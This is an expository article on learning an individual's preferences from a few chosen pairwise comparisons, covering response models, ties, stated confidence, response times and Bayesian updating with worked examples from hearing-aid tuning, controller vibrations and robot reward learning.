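# Learning a Person's Preferences from a Small Number of Chosen Comparisons

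## Why ask for comparisons, and why so few

Preference learning from pairwise comparisons is a family of statistical methods for working out what a person likes from their choices between pairs of options. Engineers use it to tune devices to their wearers and to teach robots how to behave. The methods are most useful when no instrument can measure what matters, such as how natural a voice sounds or how comfortable a walking pattern feels, and when the person will answer only a few dozen questions before losing patience or concentration.

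A modern hearing aid has several adjustable parameters, including how much it amplifies, how it evens out loud and soft sounds, and how hard it suppresses noise. A hearing-care professional starts from a formula based on the wearer's hearing test, then makes changes by trial and error according to what the wearer says is wrong. Nielsen (2015), in *Systems for Personalization of Hearing Instruments*, points out that the wearer has to put a sensation into words, and the professional has to guess what those words mean for the parameters. With Nielsen's alternative, the wearer only has to listen to two settings and say which is better.

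Each such question is a pairwise comparison, or query. The method assumes that every setting has a utility, a number for how much the person likes it. Utilities can't be observed, so the software infers them from the person's choices. The preference model consists of an estimated utility for every setting, including the many the person has never tried, and the uncertainty of each estimate. The query budget is the number of comparisons the person can answer before the session has to end, and it can be very small. Within ten to twenty rounds, Nielsen's system, with up to four parameters to adjust, reached a setting that users significantly preferred.

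### Comparisons instead of ratings

A score out of ten gives more detail than a comparison, but it relies on a stable inner standard, which people do not seem to have. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) names two problems with scores: drift, where the meaning of a given score changes over time, and anchoring, where the first few examples set the standard for all the rest. A wearer who gives the first setting a 7 has heard no other setting to compare it with, and by the twentieth may mean something different by a 7.

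Training helps only partly, because one person's ratings can shift from day to day even after careful training, as Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) note in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*. They cite a well-known collection of image-quality ratings gathered in seven sessions, each covering one kind of distortion. Scores from different sessions were not comparable, and the collection's creators had to run eight more experiments to align them.

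A system fitted to one person's ratings is affected only if that person uses the scale inconsistently. Differences between people, such as my 7 being your 5, are a common complaint about ratings and a nuisance in surveys, but they don't matter here.

Comparing two items demands less of a person than rating each one. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a paper on judging dialogue systems, describes the choice between two dialogues as local, meaning that the judge has to be consistent only within that pair and not across everything seen so far.

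In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, randomly assigning each person either to give numbers or to compare items in pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons to grade both groups the same way. When judging distances between cities, people who compared directly were wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for the comparisons derived from numbers. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 6% and 18%. Direct comparisons were more accurate even though numbers contain more information, since two numbers can be turned into a comparison but a comparison can't be turned back into two numbers. Comparing was also quicker in all seven tasks, although part of the time saved may come from having fewer answers to give. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two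 things by scoring each one first.

The evidence about personal preference is weaker than these figures suggest. Five of the tasks had true answers, but the other two, rating advertising taglines and judging the relevance of search results, asked for opinions. For those two, the researchers counted disagreement between answers as error, although two people can disagree about a tagline without either being wrong. The gap was also small, at 29% against 31% for the taglines and 22% against 27% for the search results. An experiment on touch is closer to the case of interest. In *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), participants rated sensations that ultrasound produced on the skin, then compared those with similar ratings. The comparisons distinguished between sensations that had received the same rating.

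Ratings have some advantages over comparisons. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, recommends ratings for more than three options, because the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of options, while comparing every pair soon becomes impractical. Ratings can also show how good each option is on its own. A wearer who dislikes every setting must still pick one from each pair, so the choices alone can't show that all the settings were bad.

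In theory, too, neither scores nor comparisons are better in general. Suppose people give *n* scores spread evenly over *d* options, each with random error of variance σ². Shah and colleagues show that the best guaranteed mean squared error per option is *d*σ²/*n*. For comparisons, they prove bounds with the same factor *d*/*n*, multiplied by the variance of the comparison noise and by constants that get worse as the utilities spread further apart. So having more options or more answers does not favor either method. In the follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), the choice depends only on how noisy each kind of answer is and on the range of the utilities. Both results assume that *n* is large enough, which a few dozen answers may not be.

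### What one answer is worth

Comparisons are easy to answer, but each answer provides little information. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, the information in the toss of a fair coin, whereas a score from 0 to 100 could in principle carry more than six. A choice carries less than one bit when the answer is predictable. If the preference model already gives a 95% chance that the person will pick the left-hand setting, the answer carries less than 0.3 bits on average. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk accordingly advise leaving out comparisons with an obvious result, such as the most distorted image against the least.

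The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of options. Each of *n* options can be compared with *n* − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Forty settings give 780 pairs. Four parameters with ten levels each give 10,000 settings and nearly 50 million pairs.

Efficient sorting reduces the number of comparisons, but not by enough. If the person never contradicts themselves, a standard sorting method ranks *n* options in about *n* log₂ *n* comparisons, or 213 for forty settings. No method can do much better when the settings are unrelated, because forty settings have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders, and identifying one takes 160 one-bit answers.

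The rest of the saving has to come from an assumption that the settings are related. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) place every option at a known point in a space of *d* dimensions and assume that the person prefers whichever option is closer to an unknown ideal point. In two dimensions, the settings are points on a map, and comparing two of them shows which side of the line halfway between them the ideal point is on. Very few of the possible rankings are compatible with such a map. By Jamieson and Nowak's counting formula, forty settings in a plane allow 294,711 rankings, so 19 answers would be enough to identify one if each gave a full bit of information.

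Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm asks only about pairs that earlier answers leave open. The average number of questions it needs to rank *n* settings in *d* dimensions grows in proportion to *d* log *n*. Choosing questions at random takes far more, because a few answers confine the ideal point to a small region. Most of the lines halfway between two settings miss that region, so the earlier answers already settle those pairs. Their bound implies that forty random questions about forty settings in a plane have at most a 0.3% chance of fixing the ranking, and that a 50% chance would take at least 552 of the 780 pairs. They compare the adaptive approach to an optician finding a good prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times.

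These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of choosing questions, because they assume that the goal is an exact ranking, which few applications need, and that people answer without mistakes. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) reports that one adaptive method left many pairs unresolved and hardly reduced the number of queries. A later section covers the evidence on how much choosing questions helps with real people.

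### The loop

Most of the systems in the sections that follow run the same five steps.

1. Start with a belief. Before the first answer the software has a prior, a probability distribution over the utilities this person might have. It usually includes the assumption that similar settings have similar utilities.
2. Choose a pair. A selection rule scores the possible comparisons and picks the next one.
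3. Get an answer. The person tries both options and names the better one. People contradict themselves, so the software treats the answer as evidence, using a response model that gives the probability of each answer for any pair of utilities.
4. Update. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the answer into a posterior, which serves as the prior for the next round.
5. Stop, when the budget runs out or when another answer would change little.

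The person has to wait while the software updates its estimate and chooses the next question. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, recall that participants in an earlier robot study raised concerns about how slow the procedure was. They therefore choose several questions at once. Because the software picks the whole batch before seeing any answers, the questions must differ from one another as well as being informative, or several will be nearly redundant.

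### Two aims

Which questions are best depends on the goal of the session. One goal is to learn the person's whole preference function, which gives the utility of every setting, good or bad. A robot needs this to plan in new situations, where it will have to rank movements that never came up in a question. Another goal is to find one setting the person likes, without learning the utilities of the others precisely. This is enough for a wearer who will go home with a single program.

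Finding the best option takes fewer comparisons than finding the full order. Yona, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Label Comparisons*, note that *k* − 1 chosen comparisons find the best of *k* options. One simple way is to keep the current winner and compare it with each remaining option in turn. For forty settings, that means 39 comparisons, against at least 160 for the full order. This again assumes that the answers are perfectly consistent, but not that the settings are related.

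An experiment in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* shows that reducing uncertainty and finding the best option can call for different comparisons. Five people searched for a target among 38 computer-rendered materials by repeatedly saying which of two images looked more like it. One image was always the best found so far. The software chose the other in one of three ways, each used in 50 trials: at random, by greatest uncertainty about its utility, or by greatest expected improvement over the current best. People needed an average of 18.4 clicks with random images, 17.9 with the most uncertain ones and 8.6 with expected improvement. According to the tutorial, the most uncertain images tend to sit in the corners of the parameter space, where an answer gives little information about other images. The test favored expected improvement because it scored each rule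 by how soon people found one particular image. People were also matching a target, which is probably easier than judging by their own taste.

### Where the methods come from

The founding idea came from the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that the same observer, shown the same pair on different occasions, gives different answers. How often each answer occurs indicates how far apart the two things are for that observer, with no physical measurement involved. Thurstone later called the resulting unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but stressed that it allows checks of internal consistency. The method required a lot of data. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone described the ideal case as a single observer who judges every possible pair several hundred times.

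Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the other classic model of choice in 1952, for cases with no natural measuring scale. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed it for chess in 1929, as Bradley acknowledges in *Paired Comparisons* (1982). One of Bradley and Terry's examples shows why it is useful to model a single person. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, judging each pair of diets five times. One taster chose the first diet once, and the other chose it seven times. Their combined totals for the three diets were 8, 12 and 10, which suggest near indifference and don't describe either taster's preferences.

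Market researchers began using paired comparisons for product tests, and some of their surveys later became adaptive, with software choosing each question based on the respondent's earlier answers. Machine learning added more flexible models of utility. In 2005 Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani combined Thurstone's model with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, so researchers no longer had to fix the shape of a person's preferences in advance. Nielsen credits Tom Heskes and Bert de Vries with first proposing, also in 2005, to use machine learning to personalize device parameters from forced choices between two settings.

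Reward learning for robots uses the same kind of data. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes how to infer a reward function, the numerical objective a robot tries to maximize, from people's choices between robot movements. It uses comparisons because people's demonstrations of a task are often poor. Developers of language models also train reward models on people's choices between two responses, but they usually pool answers from many raters, whereas someone fitting a device has only one person to ask.

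## How an answer depends on what the person prefers

A wearer who slightly prefers one hearing-aid setting to another will usually pick it, but not every time. The response model gives the probability that they will pick it, and the software uses that probability to work out how much one answer should change its estimates. The likelihood of a set of utilities is the probability of getting all the answers received if those utilities were correct. If the answers are independent, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Bayes' rule gives more weight to utilities with a higher likelihood.

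### Two formulas for one choice

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person chooses option A over option B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*u*A − *u*B)))

where *u*A and *u*B are the two utilities and *k* is the scale. This curve is the logistic function. When the utilities are equal, the probability is 0.5 whatever the scale. When they differ, the scale determines how reliably the person picks the better option. If A is better by 2, the person chooses it with probability 0.88 at *k* = 1 and 0.73 at *k* = 0.5. At *k* = 0 every answer is a coin toss.

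A lower scale makes each answer much less informative. Suppose the software has established that two settings differ by 2 but has no information about which is better. One answer then carries 0.47 bits at *k* = 1 and 0.16 bits at *k* = 0.5, so the less consistent person has to answer about three questions to provide as much information as the other provides with one. The scale can also fall during a session as the person tires, which a later section covers.

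Thurstone's model leads to a similar curve from an assumption about perception. As *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) sets it out, the person perceives each option's utility with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and picks whichever option seems better at that moment. Each option has its own error, so the perceived difference has a standard deviation of √2σ, and

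P(A over B) = Φ((*u*A − *u*B) / (√2σ))

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. This is the probit form. More noise has the same effect as a lower scale, and with σ = 1.2 a difference of 2 again gives 0.88.

The two curves are hard to tell apart until the difference in utility is large. If A is better by 6, the person chooses B about once in 400 times under the logistic form with *k* = 1, and about once in 4,900 times under the probit form with σ = 1.2. An accidental wrong answer to an easy question therefore distorts the estimated utilities more under the probit form, because the software has to change them more to make such an unlikely answer plausible.

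Choices alone can't separate the scale from the utilities. Doubling every utility and halving *k* leaves every probability the same, so a careless person with strong preferences looks the same as a careful person with weak ones. Asking the same questions again doesn't help, because how often the answers agree also depends on the product of *k* and the utilities. The software therefore has to fix something in advance. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) fixes both the noise and the typical spread of the utilities. This sets the units, but it also builds in a guess about how consistent the person is. The guess seems to matter little for finding a good option, since performance in the paper's simulations stayed similar with the noise set anywhere from a quarter to four times its usual value.

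### When two options are nearly equal

Most systems make the person choose even when the two options seem equally good, or good in different ways. The formulas allow for this by putting the chance of either answer near 50% when the utilities are close. But the recorded choice is the same whether the person was torn or certain. To find out that two options are close in utility, the software would have to repeat the comparison several times and get mixed answers, which is hardly possible with only a few dozen questions.

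Near-ties are also more common than one might expect, because software that looks for useful questions can end up choosing them. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed up to 10 meters per second is equally plausible. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 would split the range in half, but nobody can see the difference. The researchers also asked people after each question whether they could tell the options apart, and one popular selection rule had produced several pairs that people couldn't distinguish.

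The simplest model of a near-tie comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1956 that a person prefers A to B only if A's utility is higher by more than a threshold, the just noticeable difference. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that a person may be unable to tell either of two settings from a third, yet still notice a difference between the two. If the threshold is 1 and three settings have utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1.4, the person can't tell the first from the second or the second from the third, but prefers the third to the first. Software that merged every pair the person couldn't tell apart would soon treat good and bad settings as the same.

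Luce's rule does not allow for mistakes, so newer models combine the threshold with noise. Bıyık and colleagues use a logistic version. With *k* = 1 and a threshold δ, the probability of answering "A" is 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (*u*A − *u*B))), the probability of "B" is the same with the utilities swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". When δ is zero, the model becomes the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the probabilities for δ = 1, the value they used in their simulations.

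| A is better by | "A" | "About equal" | "B" | "B" if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Wrong answers become less than half as common at a difference of 2. Bıyık and colleagues found fewer wrong answers in all their simulations when the simulated users could say "about equal". *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* (2018) uses another version of Bradley–Terry with ties, in which one parameter rises as the person becomes less able to state a precise preference. Erarslan and colleagues add the threshold to the probit form and have the software learn its size along with the utilities.

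They tested this on seven functions that stood in for a person's utility. Depending on the function, the simulated user couldn't tell the two options apart in 10% to 34% of random pairs. After 30 rounds, the version with a learned threshold was better at ordering random pairs on all seven functions than the version with the threshold fixed at zero. On one of the smoother functions, it ordered 90% of pairs correctly, compared with 82% for the fixed threshold. The test favored the method because the simulated user followed exactly the rule that the method assumes. When the simulated user always had a definite preference, an existing method without a threshold found better options. The learned-threshold method did better only once about one pair in ten was a tie.

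*Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization* (2020) reports that a method that modeled ties beat two older methods, even though the older ones received a definite answer for every pair, even when the options were nearly tied. But the methods also chose their questions differently, so the tie model may not explain the result.

People seem to answer "about equal" sparingly. In a trial by Erarslan and colleagues, three operators adjusted the temperature, water feed and screw speed of a machine that makes plant-based meat substitutes, comparing each new sample with the previous one while both were warm. Over 30 rounds, each operator answered "about equal" two to four times, close to the rate at which this answer began to help in the simulations. All three were satisfied with the final settings, and none found better ones by hand in one to four attempts. The trial had no version without the "about equal"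 answer, so it doesn't show what that answer contributed.

An "about equal" button takes almost no effort to use and spares the person from having to choose when they can't. But the software then has to estimate one more parameter from the same few answers, and it learns less if the person presses the button to avoid thinking.

### Stated confidence

Another way to separate firm answers from guesses is to ask how sure the person is. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) did this while fitting a game controller's vibrations to individual users. After each choice, the person rated their confidence from 1 (very unsure) to 5 (very sure). The software then used the probit form with a different amount of noise for each confidence level. The noise values came from pilot studies and simulations. The right-hand column is calculated from these values and leaves out a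 small amount of extra noise that the formula adds to every answer.

| Stated confidence | Noise | Chance of choosing an option that is better by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 3.35 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.01 | nearly 1 |

An answer with a confidence of 1 hardly changes the estimates, while the model treats an answer with a confidence of 5 as practically certain. A confident mistake therefore distorts the estimates a lot, because the model allows for almost no noise in such answers.

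The study used an ordinary Xbox controller, which has a low-frequency motor and a high-frequency one. Four parameters defined each three-second vibration: the overall intensity, the balance between the motors, the number of pulses per second, and the fraction of each cycle the pulse lasted. Thirteen people aged 18 to 43 made 40 comparisons each and could replay the vibrations as often as they liked. The software chose each pair by its expected information gain. Because a person's confidence is unknown until they answer, the software assumed the same noise for every future answer.

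After the 40 comparisons, the preference model correctly predicted 48 of the 52 answers (92.3%) in a validation round. This was an easy test, because none of the questions compared vibrations with similar estimated utilities. Each person answered only four questions. One compared the model's best vibration with its worst, another compared the best with a middling one, and a third used two very different vibrations with clearly different estimated utilities. The fourth repeated the middling comparison with the sides swapped.

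A second check used no comparisons. The participants adjusted the four parameters by hand to make their ideal vibration, and the model ranked that vibration above 81.2% of the possible ones on average. Zhang and colleagues take this as strong agreement, but the model still ranked nearly a fifth of the possible vibrations above the person's own, on average. However, people can fail to find the vibration they like best when adjusting four parameters at once.

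The workload was low. Forty comparisons took an average of 12 minutes and 43 seconds, or about 19 seconds each including replays. Overall workload was 3.71 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored here from 0 to 20. Effort scored highest at 7.69 and frustration lowest at 1.62. Satisfaction with the recommended vibration averaged 6.54 out of 7. Participants disagreed most about whether the confidence rating had helped them decide (average 5.62, standard deviation 1.89).

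Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a person's tastes do not drift during the 40 comparisons and that similar vibrations have similar utilities. Their model leaves out fatigue, careless answers and the way skin gets used to vibration, and it doesn't use response times. The study had no group that answered without confidence ratings, so it can't show whether asking for them improved the fit.

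That question warrants caution because a confidence rating, like any other rating, depends on an inner standard that may shift. People may also use the scale differently, but the software converts everyone's 3 into the same amount of noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting the conversion to each person, but that would use up some of the few answers available. Bıyık describes a related kind of answer, in which the person moves a slider between the two options to show how strongly they prefer one. This relies on a similar inner standard.

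### Response time

The software can also record how long the person takes to answer, which takes no extra effort from them. People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and to hesitate when the options are close. Researchers usually describe this with the drift-diffusion model from psychology, which treats a decision as a build-up of noisy evidence.

1. The evidence starts at zero, midway between a boundary at +*b*, which stands for choosing A, and one at −*b*, which stands for choosing B.
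2. While the person considers the options, the evidence drifts toward the better one. The rate of drift, *v*, is the difference in utility, and random fluctuations push the evidence up and down along the way.
3. The person answers as soon as the evidence reaches a boundary. The boundary it reaches is the choice, and the time it took is the response time.

A more cautious person has boundaries further apart, so they take longer and make fewer mistakes. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) that without response times, this model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2*bv*)), so the scale *k* is twice the boundary *b*.

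Response times can therefore separate the scale from the utilities, which choices alone can't do. A person with *v* = 2 and *b* = 0.5 and a person with *v* = 1 and *b* = 1 both choose the better option 88% of the time. But the average response time in this model is *b* tanh(*bv*)/*v*, which is 0.19 for the first person and 0.76 for the second, in the model's units of time, so the second person, who cares half as much about the difference between the options, takes four times as long to decide.

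To use response times, the software multiplies the likelihood by the probability of each observed time. Echenique and colleagues tried a method based on this model on 13,793 choices that 98 people had made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They wanted to recover the group's average preference from anonymous answers, as developers of language models might want to. With 5,000 answers, the estimate's similarity to the target was about 0.998 with response times and at most 0.994 without them, where 1 is a perfect match. The gain was small, and 5,000 is far more answers than one person will give. The method also assumes that everyone is equally cautious, which is doubtful for a group. A system fitted to one person assumes only that the person's caution stays constant, although fatigue could change it.

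Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, modelled the preferences of individuals. They asked 30 people to compare mobile phone contracts in a laboratory while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The likelihood was a product of three parts. The first was the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability of the choices. The second was for response times, which in one version of the model followed an exponential distribution whose mean falls as the difference in utility grows. The third used the time spent looking at each feature of a contract as a sign of how much the person cared about it. Jiang and colleagues report that adding the response times and looking times produced models closer to the participants' actual preferences.

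Multiplying the parts assumes that the choices, response times and gaze are independent of one another once the utilities are known. The response-time part alone adds two parameters, one for how fast the person usually answers and one for how strongly the difference in utility affects their speed. The software has to estimate both from the same few dozen comparisons.

Eye tracking requires equipment that few devices have. Response times are easy to record, but they are hard to interpret when a person has to try out the options. Participants in the controller study spent part of the 19 seconds playing three-second vibrations, sometimes more than once. A long pause can also mean that the person was interrupted.

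### Labels and longer lists

Because comparisons alone can't show that both options are bad, Bıyık has the person compare two options and also label each one "Bad", "Neutral" or "Good". The usual model for such labels divides the range of utilities at two thresholds, so "Neutral" means that the utility, plus some noise, lies between them. Each label adds one factor to the likelihood. Labels are especially useful when a bad option is unpleasant or unsafe to try, because the software can avoid options predicted to fall below the lower threshold. But the person has to make an absolute judgment each time, and the software has to estimate that person's thresholds. Bıyık's simulations assumed five times as much noise in the labels as in the comparisons.

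A person can also pick the best of several options. The Bradley–Terry model extends to this case by making the chance of picking an option exp(*k* times its utility) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. With *k* = 1, a setting whose utility is 2 higher than that of three equal alternatives has a 71% chance of being picked. A full ranking is a series of such picks, first from the whole list and then from whatever remains, and each pick adds a factor to the likelihood.

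The formula gives the wrong probabilities when a list contains near-duplicates. If a person likes two settings equally, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Adding an indistinguishable copy of the second setting changes the chance to one third for each of the three, even though the person still has only two kinds of setting to choose between.

Longer lists provide more information per answer, but not necessarily more per setting tried. If one of four settings is better than the rest by 2 and each is equally likely to be the best, a single pick provides 0.68 bits on average at *k* = 1, compared with 0.47 for the pair described earlier. But the person has to try four settings instead of two, so the information per setting tried falls from 0.24 bits to 0.17.

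*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and released in 2026) compared six interfaces in an online experiment to see how people handle different kinds of question. The 360 participants either guided software toward a good summary of a news article or adjusted the colors of a photograph, with 30 people for each combination of task and interface. One interface asked for a rating of a single result, and another for a choice between two results, with ties allowed. The other four showed longer lists. One of these collected ratings, one required a strict ranking, one allowed ties, and one also let people show how far apart the results were. Participants could answer "I don't know" and could stop when satisfied after four rounds, up to a limit of 20.

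Rating single results was the least efficient method. It took more rounds than choosing between pairs or rating lists, and more time per result than pairs. Lists took longer per round than pairs. In the summary task, pairs and ranked lists with ties did not differ significantly in time per result or number of rounds. For the photographs, the paper's text also reports no difference on either measure, but its table of statistics shows significant differences, so it is unclear whether the two methods differed there.

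People declared more ties in lists than in pairs, and the most when they could also show distances. Ou and colleagues counted every pair of results that a person ranked as equal, and a list contains more pairs (four results make six), so the higher count doesn't show that people were more often undecided. A clearer finding is that, in the summary task, people who had to give a strict ranking said "I don't know" more often than those who could give ties. Apparently, some people who can't declare a tie say they can't judge instead.

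The software in this experiment discarded every tie and every "I don't know" because its model could not represent them. The experiment therefore shows how people answer when they can express a tie, but not how much ties would improve a preference model. Ou and colleagues recommend lists with distances in general, and pairs when quick decisions matter most. That advice may not apply to fitting a device. People can look at several photographs side by side, but they have to try hearing-aid settings or walking patterns one after another and remember the earlier ones while judging the last.

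## Turning answers into a preference model

Bayes' rule turns the response model's probability of an answer into a probability for each possible set of utilities. A device with five settings is a small enough example to show all the arithmetic.

### One answer about five settings

Suppose a device has settings 1 to 5, and one of them is the person's ideal. Each setting has a prior probability of 0.2 of being the ideal. The utility of a setting is minus its distance from the ideal. If the ideal is 2, setting 2 has a utility of 0, settings 1 and 3 have −1, and setting 5 has −3. Answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a scale of 1. The person compares setting 2 with setting 4 and chooses 2.

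For each possible ideal, the software calculates how likely this answer would be if that ideal were the true one, then multiplies that likelihood by the ideal's prior probability.

| If the ideal is | Prior | Utility of 2 minus utility of 4 | Chance of "2 over 4" | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.176 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.176 | 0.352 |
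| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

The products add up to 0.5, which was the overall chance of this answer before the person gave it. Dividing each product by 0.5 gives the posterior probabilities, which add up to 1.

The answer doesn't help distinguish an ideal setting of 1 from an ideal setting of 2, because setting 2 is better than setting 4 by the same amount in both cases. The ideal could still be 4 or 5, because people sometimes choose the worse option.

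The software can now estimate the utility of every setting by averaging over the possible ideals. Settings 1 and 2 are equally likely to be the ideal, but setting 2 is the better recommendation. Its expected utility is −0.79, compared with −1.09 for setting 1, because it is closer to the other possible ideals.

Suppose the person later contradicts themselves by choosing 4 over 2. Repeating the calculation with the posterior as the new prior gives setting 3 a probability of 0.373 and each of the others 0.157. The two answers together favor setting 3 because a person whose ideal is halfway between 2 and 4 is the most likely to give both.

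This model can use a short list of possibilities because it assumes that there is only one ideal and that utility falls at the same rate on both sides of it. Without such assumptions, the list becomes too long to use. Even if each of 40 settings could take only one of three utility values, there would be 3⁴⁰, or about 12 billion billion, combinations. Most practical systems use one of two models that avoid listing every possibility.

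### A weighted sum of features

The first model assumes that a few measurable features determine how much the person likes an option, and that each feature contributes in proportion to its value. For a simulated car, Biyik and colleagues used the distance to the nearest lane, the speed, the heading angle and the distance to another vehicle. The utility of a drive is

*u* = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + *w*₃*φ*₃ + *w*₄*φ*₄

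where each *φ* is the value of a feature and each *w* is a weight that depends on the person. The software has to learn only four numbers, however many drives there are to choose from. Multiplying all four weights by the same positive number leaves the person's ranking unchanged, so the researchers limit the length of the weight vector to 1.

Weights vary continuously, so the software can't list them all as it listed the five ideals. Instead, it represents the posterior by 1,000 sampled weight vectors. To draw them, it starts from one vector and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the new vector is more probable given the answers. Otherwise, it accepts with a chance equal to the new vector's probability divided by the current one's. After many steps, the process has visited each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Biyik and colleagues use a version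 called adaptive Metropolis, which also adjusts its proposals as it runs. If 800 of the 1,000 vectors give the left-hand drive a higher utility, there is about an 80% chance that the person prefers it.

To speed up sampling, the researchers replace the logistic curve with a simpler one. It gives full likelihood to weights that agree with the answer and a likelihood that falls exponentially to those that disagree. This loses some information. In the five-setting example, the simpler curve would give ideals 1, 2 and 3 the same posterior probability of 0.306, because it treats a tie between the two options as full agreement with the answer.

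Sampling and searching for the next question took 36 to 146 seconds in tests, depending on the task. Preparing ten questions at once took about three seconds per question. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the slower method searched a continuous range of movements while the faster one picked from 500,000 pairs generated beforehand.

Even with four features, learning from real people took more than a few dozen answers. Ten people each answered 150 questions about the car and 150 about a robot that tosses an object into one of two baskets. The researchers judged by eye that the car drove sensibly after 70 questions and the robot behaved reasonably after 100. They used an older selection rule, so fewer answers might have been enough with better-chosen questions.

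The model fails when utility isn't a weighted sum of the features. If the only feature in the five-setting example were the setting's number, the model could only represent a preference for higher numbers or for lower ones, and the best setting would always be 1 or 5. Choosing 2 over 4 would count as evidence that setting 1 is best. Adding the square of the number as a second feature solves this, because a weighted sum of a number and its square can have a peak anywhere. But the designer has to know in advance that a peak is likely, and the software has to learn another weight.

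Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, give the example of a person teaching a robot arm a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, some worth more than others. Speed and angle describe a shot completely, but no weighted sum of the two can make several separate targets attractive. A linear model would need more features, such as the distance to each of the eight targets.

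Missing features are harder to deal with because more answers don't help. If a driver cares about how sharply the car brakes and no feature measures braking, the software will attribute choices based on braking to speed or distance, or treat them as noise.

### A Gaussian process over the settings

The second model, the Gaussian process, replaces the list of features with the assumption that similar settings have similar utilities. Before any answers, the utilities of all the settings have a joint normal distribution, usually with a mean of zero, and a formula called the kernel determines how closely any two of them are related. Zhang and colleagues used a common kernel for their controller vibrations, in which the covariance between two settings is

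*s*² exp(−*d*² / (2*ℓ*²))

where *d* is the distance between the settings, *s*² is the variance of each utility, and *ℓ* is the length scale, which controls how quickly the relation weakens with distance. If *ℓ* is 1 in the five-setting example, neighboring settings have a correlation of 0.61, and settings two steps apart have 0.14.

Multiplying this prior by the probabilities of the answers gives a posterior that is no longer a normal distribution and is hard to calculate with. The most common solution is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that fits it well near its peak.

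1. The software lists every setting that has appeared in a question.
2. It searches for the most probable utilities for those settings. These balance two aims, making the person's answers likely and staying close to what the prior expects. In symbols, they maximize the sum of the log probabilities of the answers minus ½**f**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**f**, where **f** is the list of utilities and **K** is the table of covariances from the kernel.
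3. It measures how sharply the probability falls away from this peak. A sharp peak means that the answers have fixed the utilities closely, and a broad one means that they have not. The approximate covariance is (**K**⁻¹ + **W**)⁻¹, where **W** is the curvature that the answers contribute.
4. It uses the kernel to extend the estimates to settings that the person has never tried.

The table applies these steps to the earlier answer, "2 over 4", with *s* and *ℓ* both set to 1. The two columns have different zero points, so only differences within a column matter.

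| Setting | Estimated utility, one ideal setting | Estimated utility, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.09 | 0.21 |
| 2 | −0.79 | 0.30 |
| 3 | −1.20 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −2.01 | −0.30 |
| 5 | −2.91 | −0.21 |

Both models rate setting 2 highest, and the answer has also changed their estimates for settings 1 and 5, which the person hasn't tried. The first model rates setting 5 lowest because it is furthest from the likely ideals. The Gaussian process rates it slightly above setting 4 because its estimates return to the average as the distance from the tested settings grows. This difference comes entirely from the models' assumptions, and one answer can't show which model is right.

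The Gaussian process also remains very uncertain. It estimates that setting 2 is better than setting 4 by 0.61, with a standard deviation of 1.11, down from 1.32 before the answer.

#### Errors in the approximation

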